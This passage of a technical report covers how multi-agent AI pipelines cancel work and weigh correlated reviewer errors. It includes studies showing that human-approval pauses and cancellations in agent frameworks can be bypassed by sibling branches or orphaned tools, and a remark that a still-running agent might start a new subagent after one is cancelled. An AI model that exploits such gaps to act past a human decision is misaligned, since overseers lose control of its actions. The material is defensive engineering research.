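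Einstein@Home tried server-side cancellation after bad data spoiled a batch of jobs. BM reported in *Canceled WUs, send_result_abort* that this slowed the program that hands out work so badly that the server stopped responding, and the project switched cancellation off. Cancelling spare work can therefore disrupt a project more than letting it run.

The rule about started tasks protects only volunteers' credit. When a late result arrives, BOINC compares it with the canonical result only to decide whether the volunteer gets credit. If the two disagree, the volunteer gets none, and BOINC doesn't reconsider the canonical result. That is reasonable if two computers rarely make the same error, but a pipeline that treated a late review this way would discard the reviewer's objection.

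### Checking only some of the results

Running every job twice cuts a project's capacity by at least half. BOINC therefore offers adaptive replication, which checks reliable computers less often. The server counts how many results in a row have passed comparison for each version of the scientific program on each computer. Once that count passes a threshold, the server sends out a second copy of a job only some of the time, with a probability that falls towards zero as the count rises. Anderson says this can keep the error rate low with little extra computing, even when some volunteers are malicious.

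The count is specific to one version of the program because a computer may calculate reliably on its main processor but not on its graphics processor. By the same reasoning, an agent's good record on small bug fixes is weak evidence that it writes database migrations well.

In the forum thread *Quorum of one?*, a volunteer asked why Einstein@Home didn't adopt the scheme, since two reliable computers must very rarely disagree. An administrator replied that the LIGO-Virgo collaboration, which runs the project's search for gravitational waves, had discussed the idea at least twice and "each time strongly voted against". The administrator was recalling these votes from memory and didn't explain them, but did give reasons for not using the scheme in the project's other two searches. One relied heavily on graphics processors, its rate of invalid results was 20 times that of the others, and astronomers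 used its results directly to choose where to point telescopes. The other used a new program that hadn't yet proved reliable. It is sensible to keep checking every result when workers often err, mistakes have serious consequences, or the track record is short.

### Separately written programs that fail together

BOINC's replication can catch a faulty computer or a cheat, but not a bug in the scientific program, because every volunteer's computer uses the same method and would get the same wrong answer. N-version programming tries to solve this by having several teams write their own programs from the same specification, running all the programs on each input, and taking the majority answer. If the programs failed independently, most of them would rarely fail at once.

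In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by having 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI.

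Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to five coding agents, using 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting configurations, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on a million inputs. There were 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently.

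Under the specification, programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake was to test the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary if the points lie almost in a line. Using a different agent didn't reliably prevent the same failures. Of 158 pairs of imperfect programs written by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

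Voting still reduced errors. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and voting is good at removing such an outlier. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each one.

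Some of the other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an ensemble of any size judges work against a specification it didn't write and can't question. If a customer's instructions are wrong, ten reviewers who check the code against them may all approve it.

### What a correlated second opinion is worth

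A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that two reviewers miss a fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's misses reveal nothing about the other's. For two equally accurate reviewers, a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same faults. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both miss it as

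*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, the first reviewer approves 100, and the second reviewer's value depends on how many of those 100 it catches.

| Correlation ρ | Faults that both miss | Faults that only the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
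| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Cancelling the second reviewer after the first approves therefore means missing 90 faults the second would have caught if their errors are independent, or 45 if the correlation is 0.5. The more accurate second reviewer isn't necessarily the better choice. If the second reviewer misses only 5% of faults but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, about 3.8% of faults get past both. With an independent second reviewer that misses 20%, only 2% would.

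For larger panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation φ, they are worth about as many independent votes as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Kohli gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, adding more similar judges could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of these "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people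 as correct. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found, across hundreds of models, that pairs often gave the same answer when both were wrong, especially if they were accurate overall or shared characteristics such as a developer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models on forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

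When models share misconceptions, a vote can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of them. The models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

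Voting can't help when every model is wrong, and correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to predict how often that happens. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of the models failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times what the pairwise correlations predicted. Seventeen cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they suggest that unanimous agreement in a large panel is less reassuring than the pairwise correlations imply.

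Using models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to judge true and false claims, and also tried two methods of reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with the other method it was slightly higher. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered much more.

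Not every test finds shared failures. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which used models to extract hazard codes for chemical substances, voting hid 36 of 37 failures by single models. If failures were independent, two particular models would have both failed in about three runs, but they never did. This is weak evidence, because the test covered only seven substances and the failures clustered on a few of them. The two models' problem substances had a 4 in 7 chance of not overlapping anyway.

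### Similar agents, similar choices

Agents built on the same model also tend to act alike when no answer is right or wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, and more than half built either a program that draws images by simulating light rays or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all use its models, but still much less than people would.

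A pipeline that starts three copies of one agent with the same prompt is close to the conditions of these experiments. Giving reviewers different evidence is probably better than giving them different names or job titles. In the database migration example, the two approvals satisfied the *f* + 1 rule for *f* = 1, but A and B had missed the same fault, so two reviewers were wrong. Only C had different evidence, so its result mattered no matter how many approvals had already arrived.

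Different evidence helps only if the group uses it. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model did so about 85% of the time, but groups using the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time.

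Developers can measure how much a second reviewer adds by counting how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches. This requires cases in which both reviewers finished and someone later established the truth. A pipeline that always cancels the second reviewer as soon as the first approves never collects such cases. With little extra computation, developers could adapt BOINC's random rechecks by letting the second reviewer finish on a random sample of jobs, even when the pipeline no longer needs its answer.

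## How do agent systems cancel work, and does the cancelled work stop?

Cancelling an agent usually means sending it a request to stop, which the agent's code and the code of any tool it is using must then act on. An orchestrator can therefore record an agent as cancelled while one of the agent's tools is still running and about to change a database.

### Passing a stop signal down the tree

An orchestrator's agents call tools, and a tool may start further programs. These form a tree of tasks, and a cancellation has to pass from the top to every branch.

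VoltAgent, a framework for building agents, cancels work with an abort signal, a shared flag that is set when every part of the program should stop. The framework passes the signal to the model provider and the tools, and subagents inherit it from the agent that started them. Each operation checks the signal before it proceeds. This works well between steps, but a tool that has just checked the signal and sent a command to a database may not check again until the database replies.

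Engineers call this cooperative cancellation, because the running code must cooperate. A stop button may depend on it too. When someone presses the stop button on an agent in the workplace chat service Slack, Slack sends an event to the app behind the agent, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*. The app should then stop the work, clean up and tell the user the work has stopped. If the app hasn't subscribed to the event, the user sees only a loading indicator, with no stop button.

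The operating system can also end a program by force. This doesn't need the program's cooperation, but it gives the program no chance to clean up, and it may not end other programs that the program started. AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026), the notes to a podcast for software testers, warns that killing an agent's main process can leave the shell commands it launched running. One remedy is to put a process and everything it starts into one group and end the whole group, as version 1.25.0 of Microsoft's Agent Framework does.

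### When one failure cancels the other branches

Structured concurrency is a way of writing programs so that a block of code that starts several tasks can't finish until all of them have ended. It is meant to keep forgotten tasks from running in the background.

Many agent frameworks are written in Python, which has a feature called TaskGroup. If one task in the group fails, Python cancels the others, waits for them to end and then reports the error. A task that succeeds doesn't cancel the others. By default, an older Python function called gather reports the first error immediately and leaves the other tasks running.

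The TaskGroup default suits a job that needs every part, but is a poor fit for independent checks. Suppose the three reviewers of the database migration run in one TaskGroup, and reviewer A loses its connection to the model provider. Python then cancels B and C, even though neither has failed. Python also cancels the other reviewers if one signals a rejection by raising an error, but not if it returns "reject" as an ordinary result. A developer who wants all the reviews can catch each reviewer's errors inside its own task, so that they never reach the TaskGroup.

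To cancel a task, Python raises a special error inside it the next time it pauses to wait for something. The task can catch this error to close its files, but badly written code can catch it and carry on. If the task has handed a slow tool to a separate thread (a line of execution running alongside the main program), Python can stop waiting for the thread but can't interrupt it.

### What the protocols mean by "cancelled"

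Protocols that connect agents from different developers also treat cancellation as a request. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, one agent can hand a task to another. The data company Redpanda offers a command that asks the second agent to cancel the task and then prints the task's state. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* (2026) describes the cancellation as cooperative and notes that the agent may already have finished, in which case the command returns the task's final state unchanged. An orchestrator that tries to cancel a review may therefore get back a completed review, and should then use the result.

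The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools. Under its November 2025 version, a program that receives a cancellation notice should stop the work, but it may ignore the notice if it can't cancel that request. The same version has an experimental feature for long tasks, in which a task marked "cancelled" must keep that status even if the work then runs to completion. So "cancelled" in this protocol doesn't guarantee that the work stopped.

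### Starting a step on a guess

Agent systems also start work that they may have to cancel. In speculative execution, a system guesses what one step will produce and starts the next step before the first has finished. If the guess is right, the system saves time. Otherwise it cancels or discards the early work and runs the later step again with the correct input.

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives a rule for when this is worth the money. Let *P* be the probability that the guess is good enough, *L* the number of seconds a good guess would save, λ the value of a second in dollars, and *C* the cost of the tokens for the early step. The expected value is

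EV = *P* · *L* · λ − (1 − *P*) · *C*.

The cost counts only when the guess fails, since the system would have had to pay for the step anyway. The operator also sets a dial α between 0, which favours saving money, and 1, which favours saving time. The system starts the step early if

EV ≥ (1 − α) · *C*.

In Fareed's example, while one agent extracts topics from a document, a second agent could start researching a guessed topic. Starting early would cost 1.65 cents and, if the guess is right, save 5 seconds, valued at 1 cent per second. Based on past attempts, the guess is right about 73% of the time. The expected value is then about 3.2 cents, well above the threshold of 0.8 cents for a dial set to 0.5, so the system starts the second agent. At these prices, it would do so if the probability were above about 25% for an operator who cared only about time, or above about 50% for one who cared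 mainly about money.

The system can revise the decision while both agents are working. As the first agent's output arrives piece by piece, the system improves its guess, recalculates *P* and cancels the second agent if the expected value has fallen below the threshold. Cancelling saves only the cost not yet incurred. In Fareed's hypothetical example, the second agent has written 300 of an expected 1,000 tokens when the first agent settles on a different topic, so the wasted work costs 0.6 cents instead of 1.65. Fareed tested the rule only on synthetic data, which confirm the arithmetic but don't show how much real workflows would save.

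Fareed's formula has no term for what the cancelled step might have found, which hardly matters when the agent was researching the wrong topic. But a developer who reused the formula to decide whether to keep a reviewer running would weigh seconds against tokens without accounting for the customer deletions the reviewer might catch.

A check that starts early, on a guessed text, needs particular care. Fareed's default test treats the guess as equivalent to the real text if they score at least 0.95 for similarity in meaning. That may be close enough for a research topic, but two plans that differ by a single "not" could probably pass, and a review of one plan shouldn't count as a review of the other. For program code, Fareed uses a stricter test that ignores only differences in formatting.

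### Keeping guesses from taking effect

Running a step again doesn't undo an email that the first attempt sent. Fareed therefore allows a step to start early only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It has no side effects, such as a search or a lookup.
- It is idempotent, meaning that running it twice leaves the same final state as running it once. Writing a customer's address under a fixed customer number is an example.
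- The system holds back its side effect, such as an email kept in a queue, until it has confirmed the guess.

A step that meets none of them has to wait, however high its expected value.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar restriction. A small, fast model guesses what a slower model, a tool or a person will answer, and the system starts the next steps before the real answer arrives. It continues from that early work only if the answer matches the guess. The system may act on a guess only if it can reverse the action or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can't affect anything outside. For example, a shop assistant can check in advance whether an item qualifies for return, but shouldn't place an order on a guess. In tests on chess, online shopping and web search, the fast model predicted up to 55% of the next actions correctly, and tasks took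 up to 20% less time.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, go further and let some guessed actions write files. Their system, for coding agents, runs each guessed action in a private copy of the project and blocks effects that it can't postpone, such as sending data over the network. The main agent continues to decide what to do next. When it asks for an action that the system has already run, the system checks four things before it uses the result:

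1. The action is the one that the main agent now wants.
2. Every file that the action read is still the current version.
3. The output meets that tool's rule for a valid result.
4. The changes that the action would make still apply.

If any check fails, the system discards the private copy and runs the action normally. In one recorded session, the system checked a file's syntax early, then discarded the result because the main agent had since edited the file. Accepted results take effect in the order the main agent asked for them, regardless of which finished first. The system never runs some actions early, including guessed edits and service restarts.

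Yu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.27 to 1.35 times on three sets of programming tasks. They audited 4,010 decisions about whether to accept a result and found no wrong acceptances. If such errors occur independently, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about one in 1,300. The second check would be useful for reviews too, since approval of an old version of a script is weak evidence about the version that will run.

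### Why one design excludes "first result wins"

Wei's proposed design, Graph Harness, excludes the rule of accepting the first result and cancelling the other branches. Wei gives two main reasons. Cancelled branches may leave partial results and side effects that the system would need a procedure to clean up. A slower branch might also have produced a better answer, so it isn't obvious that the system should accept the first one. Wei adds that other systems have solved similar problems, but with complex solutions that can themselves fail.

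Graph Harness still has some of these difficulties because it allows competitive branches. Wei excludes a rule that would act on the first branch to finish, even if that branch had failed. But once a competitive branch succeeds, Graph Harness marks the others as skipped, including any still running, and a skipped branch can't change state again. A skipped repair that had changed half a file would still need cleaning up, and a better repair that finished a minute later couldn't be restored to the plan.

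Wei also proposes stricter scheduling for steps that write or delete, so that they don't run speculatively in parallel. That would reduce partial effects, but the system could still lose a better answer that arrives second, which is the more serious loss if the branches are reviewers.

### Work that continues after cancellation

Orphaned work is work that keeps running after the task that started it has been reported as cancelled. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks to see how common it is. Each test was a tiny workflow without a language model, in which a tool made one recorded change. Khan cancelled the workflow or let it time out while the tool was running, then checked whether the change still happened.

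| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a separate thread | Cancelled, tool without a separate thread | Time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Change happens | No change | Change happens |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Change happens | No result | No change |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Change happens | No change | Change happens |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Change happens | No change | No change; refuses time limits on tools it can't interrupt |
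| CrewAI | Change happens | No result | Change happens; the caller has to wait past the deadline |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Doesn't apply | Change happens | Change happens |

In all five Python frameworks, a tool on a separate thread kept running until it finished, even after the caller had been notified of the cancellation. The same tool often stopped cleanly when it ran without a separate thread, so whether "cancel" works can depend on a detail that an operator never sees. The time-limit results are not quite comparable, because LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit of their own for a whole run, so Khan used a general one from the programming language.

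These tests show what can happen but not how often it does. Khan also searched public bug reports and found two from users whose cancelled work hadn't stopped properly. In one, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after it had been cancelled or had timed out. Two reports are too few to estimate a rate, especially since many users would never notice a change made after the work should have stopped.

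A tool can be written to notice cancellations. Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, an engine that records each step of a long job so the job can resume after a crash. In Temporal, a running step receives notice of a cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat, a regular message confirming that it is still running. A step without heartbeats made its change after the cancellation, while an otherwise identical step with heartbeats stopped before making the change.

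Cancelling can also leave work half finished. If an agent deletes the duplicate customers and stops before it adds the rule against duplicates, the shop has lost data and still has no protection against new duplicates. A database can group the two changes so that either both happen or neither does, but it can't include an email or a payment in the group. A cancelled reviewer can also leave data behind. Reviewer C was working on a copy of the live data, and if nobody deletes that copy, the shop has a second, forgotten set of customer records.

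### Sibling branches that still write

Many frameworks let a developer pause a run until a person approves an action. Khan found that the pause stops only the branch awaiting approval. Other branches in the same step keep running, and their changes can take effect before the person decides. This happened in LangGraph's Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI SDK. Khan could not test this in CrewAI, which only lets a person review an action afterwards.

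Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find when the problem occurs. All 577 changes that ran in the same step as the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 331 changes in later steps of parallel branches did, nor did any of the 363 after the approval on its own branch. In LangGraph, at least, developers can therefore protect an action by placing it in a step after the approval request.

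In another experiment, four language models chose the actions for three tasks that were likely to trigger the fault. A change got through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from none of 300 with DeepSeek's model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. The models were much more cautious on a separate set of customer-service tasks, where they mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. This approach makes the fault less frequent, but the frameworks don't enforce it.

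This could seriously affect a checking pipeline. Suppose the orchestrator asks a person to approve the migration and, in the same step, tells another agent to delete last week's backup to free up space. The person reads C's report and rejects the migration, but the agent has already deleted the backup.

### Blocking late writes with a fence

Orphaned work is hard to rule out, but engineers can stop its results from being saved. They can use a fence, which is a check that rejects changes from cancelled work at the point where those changes would take effect, such as a database or a payment service. The orphaned work may keep running and costing money, but it can't change anything behind the fence.

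Khan's version, SoundGate, is a separate program outside the agent framework. Every tool must ask it for permission before making a change, and the request identifies the run and the particular change. SoundGate then applies its rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already allowed the same change in that run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the change, it refuses.
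4. If the change needs approval, it holds the change until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it allows the change.

SoundGate let no change through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and it also blocked the late writes after cancellations and timeouts. It added about one millisecond to each write. Khan designed both the tests and the remedy, but the mechanism is simple enough that the result isn't surprising.

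The weak point is that a tool can write freely if a developer forgets to connect it to the gate. Khan's solution is to have the operating system block all network connections except those to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of silently bypassing the gate. Files and memory that programs share need separate restrictions.

A fence also can't undo a change it allowed just before the cancellation. When several services have to enforce the same cancellation, changes can get through for longer, because the cancellation reaches some services later than others. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) presents a protocol for withdrawing permissions from agents that have passed them on to other agents, and for tracking the actions that services allow while the withdrawal is still spreading.

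Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti combine a fence with the other measures in a five-phase shutdown, according to a summary in AI in Testing Daily. The system revokes permissions for the whole tree of agents, cancels the agent at the top, cancels the agents below it, fences the storage, and then collects evidence that everything has ended. Revoking permissions first is probably wise, because an agent that is still running could otherwise respond to the loss of a subagent by starting another.

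When the cancelled agent is a reviewer, a fence can block too much, because the reviewer's warnings are also writes, perhaps to the same database as everything else. If C keeps running after it is cancelled and finds the missing customers, a strict fence would block that finding along with any stray changes. A safer fence would stop C from changing customer data but still let it deliver a report.

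### Undoing what has already happened

If a change takes effect, the remaining option is compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system that relies on a log of the agent's actions. Developers can add it to most agent frameworks without changing their existing agents.

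Compensation is often incomplete. A refund returns the money, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. A second email can apologise for the first, but people will still remember the first. Restoring the migration's deleted customers from a backup would lose any orders placed after the backup, unless someone merged them in by hand. The compensating action can also fail or be cancelled halfway.

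### Sent, received, carried out and effective

An orchestrator's log may contain only the word "cancelled". *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) separates several facts that this word can hide. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no official standing, but its distinctions are useful. The table below applies four of them to the cancellation of reviewer C.

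| Stage | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The orchestrator recorded that the order left its system | The order never arrives |
| Received | The program running C confirmed that it had read this particular order | The program refuses the order or fails to act on it |
| Carried out | The program reported that it had applied the cancellation | A test that C launched is still running |
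| Effective | An observer saw no activity from C during a stated period | C is active somewhere that the observer wasn't watching |

Evidence that one stage of a cancellation happened doesn't prove that the next one did. For example, a message queue's confirmation that it accepted the order shows only that the order reached the queue. If C's tests run on three machines, each machine needs its own confirmation.

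Abak's draft forbids treating a missing report as proof that a system carried out the order, and requires "unknown" as one of the possible outcomes. A missing report doesn't prove that the order failed to arrive either, because the confirmation may have been lost. An orchestrator that receives nothing from C should therefore assume that C may still be running. It shouldn't delete the data copy that C is using, and it should look for a finished report before concluding that there isn't one.

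Stopping C also wouldn't recall a command it had already sent to another service, even if the cancellation was confirmed. Somebody would have to find out separately what happened to the command.

Developers can test the last stage before they rely on it. AI in Testing Daily suggests giving an agent a simulated database write that takes three seconds, cancelling the agent after one second, and then watching the database and the machine's list of running programs for another four seconds. The cancellation has worked if the write never appears and every program the agent started has ended. A reply that the service has accepted the cancellation doesn't count as a pass.

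## Is the first agent to finish as reliable as the others?

An orchestrator that keeps the first result and cancels the rest selects for speed. Unlike the two copies of a hedged request, agents given the same task can return different answers, and the fast ones may be right more or less often than the slow ones.

### What choosing by speed does

Suppose an agent gets a task right 60% of the time, and an orchestrator starts three independent copies and keeps the first answer.

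- If correct runs always finish before wrong ones, the first answer is wrong only when all three copies are wrong. It is right 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time.
- If wrong runs always finish first, the first answer is right only when all three copies are right, or 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time.
- If speed has nothing to do with correctness, the first answer is right 60% of the time, as before.

Whether the first agent to finish is as reliable as the others depends on why the others are slower. Some are slow because they followed a bad lead early on and keep retrying steps that can't work. Others are running tests that the faster agent skipped. In the database migration example, reviewer A was fast because it only read the script, while C was slow because it replayed the migration. If C had instead been a second copy of A that spent 14 minutes searching the wrong folder, cancelling it would have lost very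 little.

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *First Finish Search*, express this as a formula. Let α be the share of all runs that are correct, and let *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) be how common a run of length *x* is among correct and wrong runs. A run of length *x* is then correct with probability

α*f*(*x*) / (α*f*(*x*) + (1 − α)*g*(*x*)).

A short run is more reliable than average only if short runs are more common among correct runs than among wrong ones. That can depend on the kind of task, so somebody has to measure it.

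### Racing teams of agents

*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* measured this for agents that use tools. Its system, M1-Parallel, runs *n* teams on the same task, each with an orchestrator, a programmer, a command line, a web browser and a file reader. A team that reports failure gets a new plan and tries again. Let *t*₍₁₎ ≤ *t*₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ *t*₍ₙ₎ be the times at which the teams answer, and let *c*ᵢ(*t*) be team *i*'s total cost up to time *t*.

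- In early-stop mode, the user waits *t*₍₁₎ for the first answer, and the cost is the sum of *c*ᵢ(*t*₍₁₎) over all teams.
- In aggregation mode, the system waits for *k* answers and combines them. The user waits *t*₍ₖ₎, and the cost is the sum of *c*ᵢ(*t*₍ₖ₎).

The main test used OpenAI's GPT-4o on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. With three teams, early stopping was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as a single team and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. The finishing times explain both ratios. On the easiest tasks, the three teams answered after 125, 202 and 301 seconds on average, so a team picked at random would take about 209 seconds, or 1.7 times as long as the fastest. Three teams running for 125 seconds do 375 seconds of work, 1.8 times as much as one average team.

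Early stopping solved about as many tasks as a single team, so the first team to answer was roughly as reliable as any other. Waiting for all three teams and having a language model combine their answers solved 3 more of the 53 easiest tasks, 5 more of the 86 medium ones and 1 more of the 26 hardest, so the slower teams had found some correct answers that early stopping would have discarded. Waiting for all three cost 2.5 to 3.4 times as much as running a single team and usually took longer.

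A team can also finish quickly because it gives up. In one example, a team looking up the birthplaces of US presidents noticed that its searches had become repetitive, stopped early and gave a wrong answer. Another team wrote a short program to do the searching, finished even sooner and got the right answer.

The GPT-4o version in these tests dates from August 2024, and current agents are far more capable. Early stopping also kept the number of solved tasks the same with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, but newer research is mostly about how to combine or choose among finished runs. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave an extra agent tools to search the records of parallel runs and write a final answer. Across three recent model families, this beat existing methods by up to 5.3 percentage points on average, and the extra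 agent used no more compute than one additional run.

Waiting for the other agents helps most when there is a way to identify the best result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared the best of 100 single agents with the best of ten teams of ten. The teams did better on 10 of 12 tasks, with the largest gains where single agents rarely succeeded. On a task that involved formalising mathematics, the best single agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. But *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often can't tell which of their own runs is correct without an outside score. M1-Parallel remains the closest of these tests to a rule that keeps the first result, and it suggests that agents that finished first were neither more nor less reliable.

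### When short reasoning is better

The best evidence for stopping early comes from single models answering hard questions. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four such models answer each question 20 times, then compared the answers from the shortest chain, a random chain and the longest chain. The table shows average accuracy on 90 problems from mathematics competitions.

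| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

On a set of graduate-level science questions, the shortest chain had a smaller advantage, and for R1-670B it had none. Hassid and colleagues also tried stopping the remaining copies as soon as three had finished and taking a majority vote among those three answers. This was up to 33% faster than waiting for all the copies and taking a vote among them, and generally more accurate.

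These results support racing copies on the same question, but not setting one time limit for all questions. R1-670B used about 13,000 tokens per answer on the easiest third of the math problems and 28,400 on the hardest third. A limit that suited the easy problems would cut off most attempts at the hard ones.

Long chains seem to be mostly a symptom of reasoning that has gone wrong. *Re²* (2026), which collected 128 answers per problem, also found that longer answers were less accurate, typically because the model had made a serious mistake early on and couldn't recover. When *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared chains that followed the same plan and differed only in length, the link between length and accuracy almost disappeared. So racing the copies probably helps by discarding attempts that started badly.

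This pattern doesn't hold for every model. Agarwal and colleagues ran four copies of each model and kept either the first or the last to finish. On 30 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right 86.7% of the time when they kept the first and 70.0% when they kept the last. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't trained to reason at length, did worse when they kept the first (23.3%) than when they kept the last (40.0%). That is a difference of only five problems, but it is a reason to test a model before applying the rule to it.

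Chains can also be too short. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that, on questions a model sometimes gets right, accuracy was highest when a chain was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. Much shorter chains did worse. One possible reason is that the model skips checking its work. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding long irrelevant text to a question shortened the reasoning. The part before the model's first candidate answer shrank by 12%, while the part after it, where the model would check that answer, shrank by 36%.

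### Longer runs by coding agents

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) also found that coding agents took 12.6% to 82.5% more steps in failed runs than in successful ones. But agents take more steps on harder tasks, where they fail more often, so this doesn't show that the faster of two runs on the same task is the better one.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. But among agents that attempted the same task, those that succeeded took more steps, averaging 44.0 compared with 39.6 for those that failed. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Agents that read more code before their first edit and spent more of their steps on testing tended to solve more tasks.

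An orchestrator that races different agents could therefore favour the hasty ones. Racing copies of one agent may work better, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so they couldn't test that.

### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

Some pipelines work in rounds, with one agent writing a draft and another criticising it. Developers usually set a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested a rule that ends the loop when the drafts stop changing in meaning. A small program turns each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how far that list is from the previous draft's. The loop ends after two small changes in a row, or after six rounds.

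On 60 questions that required combining facts from several passages, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds of criticism. Quality, which a language model scored from 0 to 1, was only 0.004 lower, well within random variation. But keeping the first draft used 86% fewer tokens than six rounds and scored 0.030 higher, so the criticism wasn't improving the answers. Choosing the best draft for each question would have raised the score by 0.115, but no rule in the test could identify that draft. The questions had short factual answers, and the same small model wrote, criticised and scored the drafts, so the result may not apply to long documents or stronger models.

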